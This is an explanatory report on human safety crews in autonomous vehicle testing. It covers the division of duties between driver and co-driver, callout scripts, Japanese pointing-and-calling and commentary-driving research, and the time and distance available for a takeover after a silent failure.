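| Watching the road | Pilot | Driver | Pilot | Pilot | Monitor in the passenger seat |
| Watching the system's picture | Co-Pilot | Second tester | Co-pilot | Nobody on a laptop | Unspecified |
| Hands and feet at the controls | Pilot | Driver | Pilot | Pilot | Nobody; the monitor had buttons |
| Navigating after a takeover | Pilot, with a tablet | Unspecified | Unspecified | Pilot | Unspecified |
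| Logging events | Co-Pilot | Second tester, helped by the driver's spoken remarks | Co-pilot | The truck's recorder, without a co-pilot's notes | Unspecified |
| Calling base after a crash | Either or both | Unspecified | Either operator | Pilot | Unspecified |

In all the two-person schemes, the driver was responsible for the road and the second person for the software. None of the schemes gave the second person the main duty of a pilot monitoring, which is to check the same things as the person in control.

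### What the industry consortium recommends

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends at least two people on board during early-stage testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the crew as a whole still monitors the systems and the surroundings. It takes its definition of "early stage" from a US defence handbook, where the corresponding level of technology is a prototype demonstrated in its operational environment. Almost any test car on a public road fits that description at first. The consortium sets no mileage or failure rate at which the co-driver may leave, so the developer decides when the early stage is over.

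Crew resource management includes a clear division of labour. Each person should know who is responsible for what, which reduces duplicated effort and makes it easier to establish responsibility after an incident. Either person must still be free to raise a concern outside their own task. For example, a co-driver assigned to the laptop can call out a cyclist, and a driver can mention that the software has been behaving oddly.

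These two pieces of advice conflict somewhat. Having two people log the same note wastes effort, but a second person is useful in watching for hazards precisely because they duplicate the driver's work. If the driver watches the road and the co-driver watches the screen, the co-driver is free to speak up about a hazard but is unlikely to have seen it. A better division would make one person responsible for each task and also specify when the co-driver must watch the road, for example at every junction, in roadworks and near a school.

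### Why a co-driver with a laptop is a weak lookout

At 45 mph, a co-driver who looks down for four seconds to type a note misses about 260 feet of road. Co-drivers often write notes just after something has happened, when whatever confused the car may still be close by.

The consortium's rules on distraction do not solve this. They bar the driver from using personal devices, and bar the co-driver from using them while the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. But the co-driver may still operate the equipment needed to monitor the technology, and making a necessary annotation takes their eyes off the road just as texting would.

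In the earlier invented example, a co-driver who noticed half of the driver's misses cut them from 10 in every 100 faults to 7.5. If the co-driver watches the road only 40 percent of the time, and still notices half of the driver's misses during that time, they fall only to 9. The company loses most of the benefit but still pays for two people. The figure of 9 excludes any faults the co-driver catches on the screen, which may be numerous if the system's errors tend to show up there first.

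Cruise's method of having the driver speak lets the driver keep watching the road but gives the co-driver more to type. The crew could instead mark the moment with a single key and write the explanation when parked. The consortium already recommends a briefing after each trip, shift or mission, in which the crew goes over anomalies and unplanned takeovers with the engineers, and much of the detail could wait until then. However, people forget details, especially after a day with many events.

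Brad Templeton's *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* proposes moving the people who monitor the software to the back seat, so that the front passenger could watch the road as well as the driver. Templeton, who has advised Uber's unit, writes that the front passenger usually concentrates on diagnostic displays but sometimes looks out of the window and keeps the driver on task. He also imagines one person dedicated to looking left and another to looking right, or remote staff watching through headsets, but calls this overkill because it would cost too much for small teams and use up seats needed for passengers.

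A co-driver who is watching the road could also give the driver a rest. Templeton suggests that drivers take brief "eye breaks" at safe moments, once the co-driver has been warned and is watching. He thinks no one can pay constant attention, so a company should plan for lapses rather than punish each one. The breaks would work only if the co-driver stopped typing first, and the person watching the road would have no pedals. Even a two-second break may be too long in traffic.

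### One person or two

The most obvious argument for a single operator is cost. Suppose a company has 100 trained people and each car covers 120 miles a day. They can test 50 cars over 6,000 miles a day in pairs, or 100 cars over 12,000 miles alone, so single operators reach any mileage target in half the time. With the miss rates in the invented example, lone drivers would miss a third more faults per mile than pairs whose co-drivers watch the road, but only about a ninth more than pairs whose co-drivers mostly look at a laptop. A company whose co-drivers mostly type therefore gives up little safety by removing them, as long as the drivers don't have to take over the typing.

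A driver who works alone and takes over the logging loses the co-driver's small contribution as a lookout and gains a reason to look down. A button on the steering wheel or a voice recorder could let the driver mark an event without much movement, and engineers could reconstruct the rest from the vehicle's data. But the driver still has to decide what is worth recording, and thinking about the last event can take attention away from the next one.

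Another argument is that a companion is a distraction, since two people on a long shift will sometimes talk about things unrelated to the drive. The consortium's answer is to limit conversation to safe operation. A company can enforce that with cabin recordings, though few people would enjoy working under that rule. A lone driver can also get distracted by a phone, with no one there to object, or doze off. Templeton mentions a Waymo safety driver who fell asleep, which a second person would have had a fair chance of noticing.

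Developers also argue that mature software needs less supervision. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company was willing to send a pilot alone only when the truck was running a release candidate, a version of the software that might go into service, and the system performed well enough that the company no longer needed a co-pilot "for oversight or annotation". Aurora planned to keep co-pilots for development work as it added new routes, so its fleet would have some trucks with two people, some with one and some with none at the same time. Basing crew size on the software version and the route makes more sense than removing every co-driver on a fixed date, because a new route can expose faults that the old one did not.

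The problem with this argument is that rare failures are harder to watch for. The consortium warns that drivers must stay vigilant for longer as the technology improves, yet it recommends a second person only in the early stage, when frequent faults help keep the driver alert. A developer that removes the co-driver because the software has become reliable leaves the driver alone when complacency is most likely. Before doing so, the developer therefore needs to know how many faults a lone driver would catch, as well as how often the software fails.

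Companies can replace part of what the co-driver does. In a 2020 safety report, Waymo described a trained driver in the driver's seat with automatic fatigue detection, which set off an alert when the driver's eyes closed or left the road. Waymo also gave drivers small "in-car tasks" to break up the monotony and show whether they were still responsive. Uber was guarding against too much activity rather than too little, so its Pilot was supposed to do nothing except supervise. A task that keeps a driver alert on an empty road at night could distract them on a busy street.

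Aurora's trucks also carried a commercial driver monitoring system. Such a system can take over the co-driver's job of watching the driver, but not the job of watching the road. It can detect that a driver is looking away, and it does so throughout the shift, whereas a co-driver may get bored or start talking. It can't warn that the vehicle is about to hit something, and it won't sound an alarm if the driver looks straight at a hazard without realising that the ADS has missed it.

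A second person is easiest to justify when the software or the route is new, or when the company has on-screen work that someone must do. For mature software on a familiar road, one well-rested driver with no other duties may be nearly as safe as a driver whose partner is busy typing. One driver is less likely to match a pair in which the second person mainly watches the road, but no company in these accounts has published a comparison of the two arrangements. Templeton reads Uber's safety plan as conceding that its change to one operator was a mistake, but that is a judgement on one programme after a fatal crash, and it doesn't establish how much safety a second person would have added elsewhere.

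### Supervisors without normal controls

When Tesla opened its Austin ride-hailing service in June 2025, it left the driver's seat empty and put a "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells emergency crews to expect nobody in the driver's seat while the car is in autonomous mode. Electrek reported at the time that the monitor had buttons to stop the car or have it pull over. The monitor could not steer or accelerate in any normal way, or choose how hard to brake.

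The stop button worked in at least one close call. According to Futurism, a Tesla was turning into the same space as a reversing UPS truck when the monitor tapped "Stop in Lane" on the touchscreen and stopped the car. It was less clear from outside what other controls did. Aregay reported in Torque News that monitors kept a finger over the button that normally opens the passenger door, and that many people believed Tesla had turned it into an emergency brake.

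Stopping is a good response if the car fails to detect an object ahead on a slow street, but a poor one if it is drifting into oncoming traffic or has another vehicle close behind. On a level crossing, stopping could be disastrous. A person in the driver's seat can brake gently, swerve or accelerate out of the way. Electrek (2025) therefore argued that Tesla had moved its supervisors for appearances and made the service less safe. A later Electrek article described the added risk as modest as long as the cars stayed on slower streets.

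A stopped car can also stay stuck until the monitor gets out, often in the middle of the road, and walks round to the driver's seat to drive it manually, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*. The same article accepts that a car with a monitor is safer than one with no human supervision. The arrangement has some logic as a step between a safety driver and an empty car, but it leaves nobody in position to steer while the company still thinks the car needs watching.

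Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat on 1 September 2025, when it extended the service to highways. This gave them full controls again where speeds were highest. Bonk reported that by August 2026 the Austin service appeared to be running without monitors.

The passenger-seat button might have been more useful in a two-person crew, because a co-driver could use it to stop the car without waiting for the driver to hear and understand a warning. The company would have to decide whose action took priority, since the co-driver might stop the car just as the driver tried to accelerate out of danger. Templeton gives a similar warning about remote operators, saying that two people should not try to take over at once.

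When Aurora began commercial driverless runs in Texas in spring 2025, an observer rode in the rear of the cab on some trips, away from the steering wheel and pedals. A few weeks later, the observer moved to the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks. Tech.co's *Driverless Truck Company Aurora Adds Humans to Driver Seats* quotes Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, as saying Paccar asked "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". Urmson maintained that the truck did not need the observer to operate safely.

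Aurora's observer could take control from the driver's seat if something went wrong, so the role differed from a safety driver's only in its duty. Tesla's monitor was supposed to supervise the car but lacked most of the controls, whereas Aurora said its truck needed no supervision. An observer who believes that may watch less closely and be late to notice a silent failure. A company that relies on an observer for safety should write down how closely that person must watch, because the word "observer" doesn't specify it.

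Aurora's second generation of trucks, launched in July 2026 on a different manufacturer's tractor, needs nobody in the cab. On longer routes, a roadside assistance specialist may ride in the back seat to handle problems such as a burst tyre, but Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that these employees do not observe or handle the driving. In July 2026, Paccar and Volvo were still considering whether to approve operation without observers, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a brief Chinese market report.

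Kodiak, another truck developer, still had a safety observer on its Dallas–Houston runs in September 2026. The company said its trucks were completing the route without the observer taking control and that it planned to remove the observer by year's end, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). These runs are encouraging, but they don't show whether the observer would have caught a failure.

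Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and the only person on board with an emergency button may be a passenger. The *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes a button between the ceiling lights that requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support staff. The button resembles one of those that Tesla's monitors had in 2025, but the rider has no training and no duty to watch the road.

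## Callouts: what the crew says and when

A co-driver can usually act on a hazard only by warning the driver, so developers teach their crews callouts like those used in airline cockpits. Few developers have published the phrases. The fullest account is a trade magazine article on trucking, *Inside the Cab of an Autonomous Truck* (Park, 2020), which draws on interviews with Chuck Price, a pilot who was TuSimple's chief product officer, and Jon Rainwater, a driver and instructor at Waymo Via, Waymo's trucking programme.

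### The script in a truck cab

TuSimple's driver sat in the left seat and watched the road through the windows and mirrors. The software technician in the right seat looked down at a laptop, which showed the truck's surroundings as the ADS perceived them, and called out anything worth reporting. "Left corner pocket", for example, meant that a vehicle was at the truck's left rear corner. The driver checked the mirror and confirmed that it was there. The technician also called out how the truck was reacting, and the driver usually agreed.

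This confirmation did more than a pilot's read-back because the driver had to look in the mirror before answering, so the answer also served as a check on what the system had detected. If the driver saw nothing, the system might have detected a vehicle that did not exist, or the vehicle might have been in the driver's blind spot.

The driver and the technician both need to make calls. When the system misses an object, the technician has nothing to read out, just as when the lane is empty, so the driver can't tell from the silence that the system has missed something. The driver has to name the object so that the technician can look for it on the screen. Park reports that drivers had to speak up when they disagreed with the system's assessment, but they could only do so if they had heard it.

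The companies had different rules for disagreements. At TuSimple, the technician could only make recommendations, and the driver decided. Price thought this was safer because it left no confusion about who was in command. At Argo AI, according to the job advertisement *AVS Test Specialist*, the person in the right seat similarly advised the driver when to disengage. At Waymo Via, by Rainwater's account, if the two disagreed or one of them disliked what they saw, either could say "disengage" and the driver would take manual control.

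Price's rule protects the driver from competing instructions during a manoeuvre, but it requires the driver to judge a recommendation when the reason for it may be visible only on the laptop. For the decision to take over, Waymo Via's rule seems better, because an unnecessary takeover usually loses some test data while a missed one could kill someone. A company could combine the two rules by letting the technician order a takeover and the driver choose whether to brake or steer.

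The crew does not have to settle a disagreement during the drive. At Waymo Via, the technician flagged a disagreement when it happened, and engineers reviewed the data overnight and discussed it with the drivers the next day.

### Five kinds of callout

The table sorts callouts by what they are for. "Left corner pocket" and "disengage" are real phrases, and the others are invented illustrations.

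| Purpose | What prompts the call | Example | What the listener does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a hazard outside | Either person sees a road user who could get in the way, on the road or on the screen | "Left corner pocket" (TuSimple) | Looks there and confirms |
| Report an object the system has missed or misclassified | The road and the screen do not match | "Right kerb, cyclist, not on screen" (invented) | The driver gets ready to take over, or does so |
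| Announce a planned manoeuvre | The screen shows what the system will do next | "Changing left" (invented) | The driver checks that the lane is free |
| Report a change of mode | The system engages, disengages or reports a fault | "Manual" (invented) | Checks the mode indicator and repeats the word |
| Order a takeover | Either person is unhappy with what they see | "Disengage" (Waymo Via) | The driver takes control before replying |

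A hazard call should give the location before the object. A driver who hears "right kerb" can start looking there before the co-driver has finished saying "cyclist". The driver does not have to take over after every call. Rainwater described a car coming up fast behind the truck. The technician followed it on the screen while Rainwater watched it in the mirrors, with a loose grip on the wheel and a foot over the brake. He might instinctively have slowed down to give the car room, but the test was meant to show what the truck would do.

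Calls about missed or misclassified objects are more urgent because the vehicle may be about to act on wrong information. Misclassification is hard for the driver to detect alone. If the system labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, it may predict that the cyclist will move at walking pace. The driver sees an ordinary cyclist and has no reason to worry until the vehicle pulls out.

Calls about planned manoeuvres give the driver more time to react. Rainwater said he constantly predicted the truck's next move and compared his prediction with the technician's call. If the technician announces a lane change and the driver can see a car in that lane, the driver can take over before the truck starts moving. This only works for mistakes that show up in the plan, and only if the screen displays the plan early enough for someone to read it out.

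A mode call prevents confusion about whether the driver or the system is driving. The co-driver should check the indicator before repeating "manual", since the driver may have touched the brake without switching the system off.

An order to take over needs a word that the crew uses for nothing else. In a noisy cab, "disengage" could sound the same as "disengaged", which is a natural way to report a change of mode. A company that uses "disengage" as its command could avoid this by having crews always report the change as "manual".

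Other drivers' behaviour can also be a reason to stop a test, even when the system has made no mistake. Price said TuSimple generally stopped a test when "bad actors", such as an inattentive driver, appeared near the truck.

### A constructed exchange at a left turn

The following exchange is invented. A test car is approaching a green light at a junction where it has to make an unprotected left turn, meaning there is no green arrow and the car must cross oncoming traffic that isn't stopped.

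Well before the junction, the co-driver reads the plan from the laptop and says, "Turning left, will yield." The driver answers, "Left, yielding," and looks down the oncoming lane. Both now expect the car to stop and wait, so if it doesn't slow down, the driver can brake without discussion.

The co-driver says, "Oncoming, one van." The driver sees the van but also a motorcycle some distance behind it, and replies, "Van, then a motorcycle." The reply confirms the van and prompts the co-driver to check the screen for the motorcycle. The co-driver reports, "No motorcycle." Neither person can tell whether the van is blocking the sensors' view or the system has missed the motorcycle altogether. If the van is blocking the view, the system will probably detect the motorcycle once the van has passed.

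The van passes and the car begins to creep forward. The driver brakes, which switches off the ADS, and then says, "Manual." The co-driver checks the mode indicator, repeats "Manual", and presses a key to mark the moment in the log. They wait until they have parked to discuss what the system detected.

The crew had time for this exchange because the car was waiting. If the car had started to turn while the co-driver was still searching the screen, the driver should have braked without waiting for the answer. If the co-driver noticed the movement first, they should have said "disengage" instead of finishing the search. Even a short callout adds a delay, and on a fast road the driver may not have time to wait for one.

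### Limits on conversation

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that the crew discuss only the vehicle's safe operation while it is moving. It wants co-drivers to be able to speak "clearly and concisely without hesitation". Its suggested topics include important objects and situations on the road, system status, events for the trip notes, and contact with control facilities. The rule resembles aviation's sterile cockpit rule but has no exception for quiet stretches.

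The consortium's rule limits what the crew talks about but not how much. Rainwater said of the dialogue in his truck, "It's not a silent show." If a vehicle entered a position worth reporting every 15 seconds, and each call and its confirmation took three seconds, the crew would exchange 240 calls an hour and spend a fifth of the drive talking without breaking the rule. An urgent call could then get lost among the routine ones. One remedy is to report only the road users who could affect the vehicle's next manoeuvre.

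On an empty motorway at night, the crew may have nothing relevant to say for half an hour, and neither person would notice if the other became drowsy. A company could require a brief status call every few minutes, so that an unanswered call would be a warning sign, as it is in a cockpit.

The consortium permits crews to discuss trip notes, so a driver can ask the co-driver to record something. Argo AI assigned note-taking to the person in the right seat and wanted notes on both what the system did well and its faults.

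Companies have published little about how crews handle calls from base. The consortium includes these calls in the crew's communication training but does not specify who should answer them. The co-driver is the obvious choice, since the driver's only duty is safety. The consortium also prohibits headphones and earbuds and warns against letting a radio drown out the system's audible alerts. The crew should be able to ignore base until a hazard has passed, and base staff should know that silence may mean the crew is busy.

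### Evidence from Japanese railways

The best-known research on speaking aloud concerns pointing and calling, a Japanese railway practice in which a worker looks at a signal or instrument, points at it and names its state. Nishiue, who used to work on train crews, traces the practice in *Pointing and Calling* to steam locomotives, where the engineer and an assistant called out signals to each other. Railways wrote this "calling and response" into their manuals from the 1910s and added the pointing from the late 1920s. The practice therefore began as something close to a two-person callout, though the experiments described below mostly concern one person's actions.

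In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute compared four ways of doing a simple button-pressing task. According to figures reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, people pressed the wrong button 2.38 percent of the time with no precaution, 1.0 percent when they only called out, 0.75 percent when they only pointed, and 0.38 percent when they did both. Doing both cut errors by 84 percent. A safety driver needs to keep both hands near the wheel, so the relevant figure is the 58 percent reduction from calling out alone.

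Even that figure may not apply to a test car. *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) reported an experiment modelled on one from 1965, in which people had to respond to one of five visual signals. Pointing and calling reduced their errors, according to a summary in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013). But people in this kind of experiment know that a signal is coming and that they must respond to it, while a safety driver facing a silent failure has to notice that a response is needed. Calling probably helps a crew correctly read what it is already looking at, such as the mode indicator, but the experiments don't show that it helps anyone notice a pedestrian the software has missed.

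*指差しが眼球運動に及ぼす効果* (Haga, 2007), a paper on pointing and eye movements, lists four proposed explanations for why the method works. Pointing may direct attention to the object, using several senses may make the check more reliable, moving and speaking may keep the worker alert, and the extra step may prevent hasty mistakes by delaying the response. Only the last had any experimental support when Haga wrote. A delay is useful when a crew is about to engage the system, but harmful when the car is about to hit something.

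Shinohara and colleagues similarly think that pointing and calling makes people more accurate but slower, and warn that it can do harm when people need to act immediately. They add that workers who must call too many signals can become overloaded, tired and more prone to error. In their experiment, 20 people made decisions about pairs of digits under rules that could change from one trial to the next. When the rules kept changing, pointing at the cue for the rule and calling it out made people's subsequent responses faster without making them less accurate. But it also affected how long people needed to prepare, so the faster response does not mean the whole action was quicker.

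Two Japanese studies tested pointing and calling in a driving simulator, but neither measured whether drivers missed fewer hazards. *Effect on Visual Movement when Conducting "Finger Pointing and Calling"* (Kishi, Nakano and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers moved their eyes more at intersections when they pointed and called. In the other study, described by IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, five people pointed and called at traffic signals while researchers measured blood flow at the front of the brain. Brain activity rose more than it did with pointing or calling alone.

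### Evidence from commentary driving

Commentary driving is closer to a safety driver's work. The driver describes aloud what they can see, what might happen and what they intend to do about it. Advanced drivers and emergency-service drivers learn the technique, and New Zealand requires new drivers to give a commentary in the test for a full licence.

Commentary training has had some good results. Crundall, Andrews and colleagues (2010) reported one in *Commentary training improves responsiveness to hazards in a driving simulator*. *Hazard Perception in Older Drivers With Eye Disease* cites a programme that included commentary exercises, after which older drivers responded to hazards 0.81 seconds faster than before.

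In *Producing a commentary slows concurrent hazard perception responses* (Young, Chapman and Crundall, 2014), people who gave a commentary during a hazard perception test responded to hazards more slowly than people who stayed silent, even though they looked at the hazards just as soon. A second experiment included a shorter, clipped commentary, which was no better than the full version. Brief wording alone may therefore not make continuous talk harmless.

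Young, Crundall and Chapman (2017), in *Commentary driver training*, then tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of talking. They assigned 48 drivers, with an average age of 20, to four groups. Two groups watched a 30-minute video of a drive with an expert's commentary, and two watched it without sound. All four groups then watched two sets of video clips and pressed a key whenever they saw a hazard. During these clips, one group from each pair gave their own commentary and the other stayed silent. Everybody was silent for a third set.

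The drivers who had heard the expert and then spoke themselves found fewer hazards, and responded more slowly, than the drivers who spoke without having heard the expert. They still did worse in the second set of clips, after a full set of practice. Talking did not harm the performance of drivers who had received only brief instructions. A likely explanation is that imitating an expert takes more effort than describing the road in one's own words. Among the silent drivers, those who had heard the expert found more hazards in the first set, but not in the second. In the final set, all four groups did equally well.

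These groups had about a dozen people each, and young drivers watching clips may behave differently from experienced safety drivers. Still, the results support using commentary in training and keeping the driver's speech short on the road. In a crew like TuSimple's, the co-driver does most of the talking and the driver only confirms, which reduces the load on the person who has to react. A lone driver narrating a trip into a voice recorder is closest to the experiment, and would do better to record a brief remark after an event than to talk throughout.

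No published study appears to have tested callouts in automated test vehicles. The nearest work is on ordinary travellers. In *Two For The Road*, Large, Harvey and colleagues put 18 established driver-passenger pairs in a simulator of a Level 3 car for three half-hour journeys, presented as days out. A direct test would show the same silent failures to crews with a script, crews without one and drivers working alone, and compare how many each group missed. Until then, the case for callouts rests mainly on the fact that two people looking at different things have to talk to compare what they see.

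### How callouts fail

Crews may stop making the calls. For *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) watched a building site in Osaka from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m. He counted 70 tasks that required pointing and calling, and did not see the workers do it once. Nishiue thought as a trainee that the calls were just for show. Soon after he started working alone as a conductor, he failed to call out the departure time and signalled the driver to leave a minute early, but the driver noticed and waited. In a two-person crew, one person can likewise catch the other's mistake, as long as both care about missed calls.

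Everyday words can be misunderstood even when people speak up. For example, a driver might ask whether the car is turning left, and the co-driver might answer "right", meaning "correct". "Clear" is also risky, because a driver who misses the first word of "not clear" hears permission to go. A script can replace "right" with "correct" and "not clear" with "wait".

Some people hesitate to correct a partner. *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity* reports that inquiries into major rail accidents have blamed "authority gradients", or differences in authority, among workers. A technician who is only allowed to make recommendations to an experienced truck driver could easily wait to be sure and speak too late. A fixed command such as "disengage" makes speaking up easier because it expresses doubt about the vehicle without accusing the driver. But the technician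 will soon stop using it if the company treats every unnecessary takeover as a mistake.

The hardest failure to notice is a confirmation from someone who has not really checked. *Side errors in neurosurgery and human factors training* describes an operation to remove a tumour from the left side of a patient's head. Before the first incision, the anaesthetist, the scrub nurse and the operating surgeon completed the required check as normal. They agreed aloud that the operation was on the left and that they had prepared the left side, but they had prepared the right. The surgeon had cut into the scalp and muscle when a consultant returned, checked the scans and stopped the operation.

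A driver who has confirmed hundreds of vehicles in a row could likewise say "confirmed" without checking the mirror. The script can make this harder by requiring the driver to add a detail that the co-driver has not supplied. If the co-driver says "left corner pocket" and the driver replies "white van", the driver has almost certainly looked.

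## Taking control and the seconds available

A driver who has looked at a hazard, and even described it aloud, still has to act on it. After a silent failure, the driver may have only a few seconds to do so, and a co-driver's warning uses some of that time.

### From noticing to stable control

A takeover begins when the driver notices that something is wrong. The clue may be something the car hasn't done, such as slow for a parked van. The driver must then work out whether the car has failed to detect the van or is just braking late. Next, the driver decides whether to take over and whether to brake or steer, and moves their hands and feet. The takeover is complete only when the car is clear of the danger and the driver has it under stable control.

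*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the process into similar steps. It defines takeover time as the interval between an alert or a critical event and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. This measure leaves out everything after the first input, when the car may still be getting closer to a crash.

Recordings of ordinary drivers on real roads show how long a conflict with the vehicle ahead can last after a takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems, excluding those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, usually by a fraction of a second. In 2,031 cases,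 the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter took more than five.

### Hands, feet and controls

Argo AI expected its drivers to keep their hands hovering near the wheel at 8 and 4 o'clock, according to Deadline Detroit's *When Autonomous Ford Testers in Detroit Grab the Wheel Back* (2019). A driver who also keeps a foot over the brake needs almost no time to reach the controls. On real roads, drivers using a hands-free Level 2 system took over in an average of 2.4 seconds with both hands off the wheel and 1.8 seconds with at least one hand on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 m in those extra 0.6 seconds.

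A hand on the wheel can also resist a sudden steering error. In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, a study of 61 people driving at up to 110 km/h, participants with one hand on the wheel could recover from an unexpected twist of up to 1.7 newton metres, about what a 1 kg weight would produce hanging from the rim of a wheel 35 cm across. This limit applies to the vehicle tested, and a truck would need its own.

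Drivers can feel the wheel begin to turn if their hands are resting on it, but not if they are hovering over it. However, a driver who rests their hands too heavily may switch off the ADS by accident. Cruise's rule that drivers keep both hands on the wheel helps them detect a turn early, while Argo AI's hovering posture makes unintended disengagements less likely.

Argo AI's drivers could regain control by tapping the brake or accelerator, or by gripping the wheel with some pressure. On the centre console, a yellow button disengaged the ADS without stopping the car, and a red one shut down both the ADS and the powertrain. Nobody had needed the red button by June 2019. In an emergency, the pedals and wheel are better than a button because the movement that disengages the ADS also starts to slow or steer the car.

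### Precautionary and forced takeovers

In a precautionary takeover, the driver takes control because they expect a situation that the ADS may handle badly. In a forced takeover, the driver has to act because the ADS has given up control or is about to do something dangerous. Argo AI called these voluntary and involuntary disengagements and trained its drivers to prefer voluntary ones. It also made some takeovers compulsory, for example in school zones and when an emergency vehicle approached with its lights on.

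An early takeover loses test data. To recover it, Argo AI reconstructed the situation in a simulator and let the software continue from the point where the driver intervened. The company saw "no upside" to letting such situations play out on the road. Simulation reduces the conflict between safety and testing, but its results depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

Skilled drivers seem to take over early when they can choose the moment. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a car with a dummy wheel and a video view of the road, while a hidden professional driver imitated an automated system. The assessors took control 43 times without an alert, and the experimenters issued 88 alerts. Some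 of the 43 takeovers may have been for motorway exits, which the assessors had to handle themselves. The experimenters also differed in how far they let situations develop before issuing an alert. This study is among the closest recent ones to research on trained safety drivers, but the assessors were new to the system and had a hidden driver to keep them safe.

### How far the car travels

A car's total stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking begins plus the distance it covers while braking:

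distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. The second term follows because a car that slows steadily takes v ÷ a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed while braking.

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 23.5 m before braking. Braking hard at 7 m/s² takes about another 17.5 m, so the car stops after about 41 m. If only the co-driver has noticed the hazard, and the callout takes an assumed 1.2 seconds to say and understand, the car travels about 19 m further and needs about 60 m in all.

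Suppose the object is 50 m away when the co-driver notices it. A driver who noticed it at the same moment could stop with about 9 m to spare, but one who reacts only after the callout would hit it at about 26 mph. The callout still helps, because without it the car might hit the object at 35 mph.

The table shows the calculation for other speeds, with the same assumptions about reaction time, braking and the callout. Each total is rounded after its parts are added.

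| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Total with a callout first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 17 m | 9 m | 26 m | 39 m |
| 35 mph | 23 m | 17 m | 41 m | 60 m |
| 45 mph | 30 m | 29 m | 59 m | 83 m |
| 65 mph | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m | 139 m |

These distances assume a dry road and a driver who brakes hard immediately. Wang and Zhou found a median peak deceleration of only 3.3 m/s² after takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. At that rate, a car travelling at 35 mph would need 37 m to brake to a stop instead of 17. But many of those drivers may not have needed to stop, so the figure doesn't show how hard they could have braked.

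Waiting to see whether the car will brake can use up the driver's margin. If the ADS normally slows at a gentle 3 m/s², then at 35 mph it has to start braking about 41 m before the object. A driver who waits until that point, sees that the car isn't slowing and takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 17 m left. That is just enough for an emergency stop, with no time for a callout or to wonder whether the car is just braking late. To keep a margin, the driver has to take over earlier or have some other evidence that the ADS has detected the object.

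A truck that drifts sideways can leave even less time. An American motorway lane is typically about 3.7 m wide and a truck about 2.6 m, so a truck in the middle of its lane has roughly half a metre on either side. If its heading is off by one degree at 65 mph, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the line in one second, before a 1.2-second callout has ended. If a vehicle in the next lane were another half metre away, the callout and a 0.8-second reaction would use up all the time before a collision. Only the driver can correct this error in time, preferably with a hand already on the wheel.

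Callouts therefore help mainly when they come before the fault. If the co-driver says "lane lines end ahead" ten seconds early, the driver can take hold of the wheel or switch off the ADS. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about 0.54 seconds sooner when they could anticipate the alert, although this estimate comes from no more than five studies. At 35 mph, that would save about 8 m of travel, whereas the car covers 19 m while the driver waits for a callout made after the fault. A late callout saves time only if the driver would otherwise have noticed the problem more than 1.2 seconds after the co-driver did.

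Knowing the car's plan may help for the same reason. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites evidence that projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improves takeovers after silent failures. A co-driver who reads the plan aloud gives the driver some of this information, but more slowly and in less detail.

### How quickly people take over

The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption, and measured times vary widely. Across 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual experimental conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of the variation came from how much time people had, since those who faced no immediate danger often checked their surroundings or adjusted their seat before taking over. In the most urgent conditions, the average was 2.25 seconds.

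Comparisons within experiments are more useful for a test programme. People holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who were not. An alert shortened takeover time by 0.58 seconds. People responded about one second faster on their second takeover, which supports practising takeovers before public testing.

A safety driver should usually take control faster than the 2.72-second average reported by Zhang and colleagues. They excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, and participants in nearly three-quarters of the conditions were doing something other than driving. But most participants received an alert, which a safety driver doesn't get in a silent failure, and the averages left out people who never responded. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. The average is therefore a poor estimate for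 safety drivers and could be too high or too low.

Data from real test fleets suggest a faster response. Using reports from companies testing in California, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a disengagement. At 35 mph, the car would travel 13 m in that time, instead of the 23 m in the worked example. But a disengagement alerts the driver that the automation has stopped, so the figure excludes the time needed to notice a silent failure. The companies also reported these times themselves. California required them only in early versions of its annual report, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), so the reports provide no recent series for comparison.

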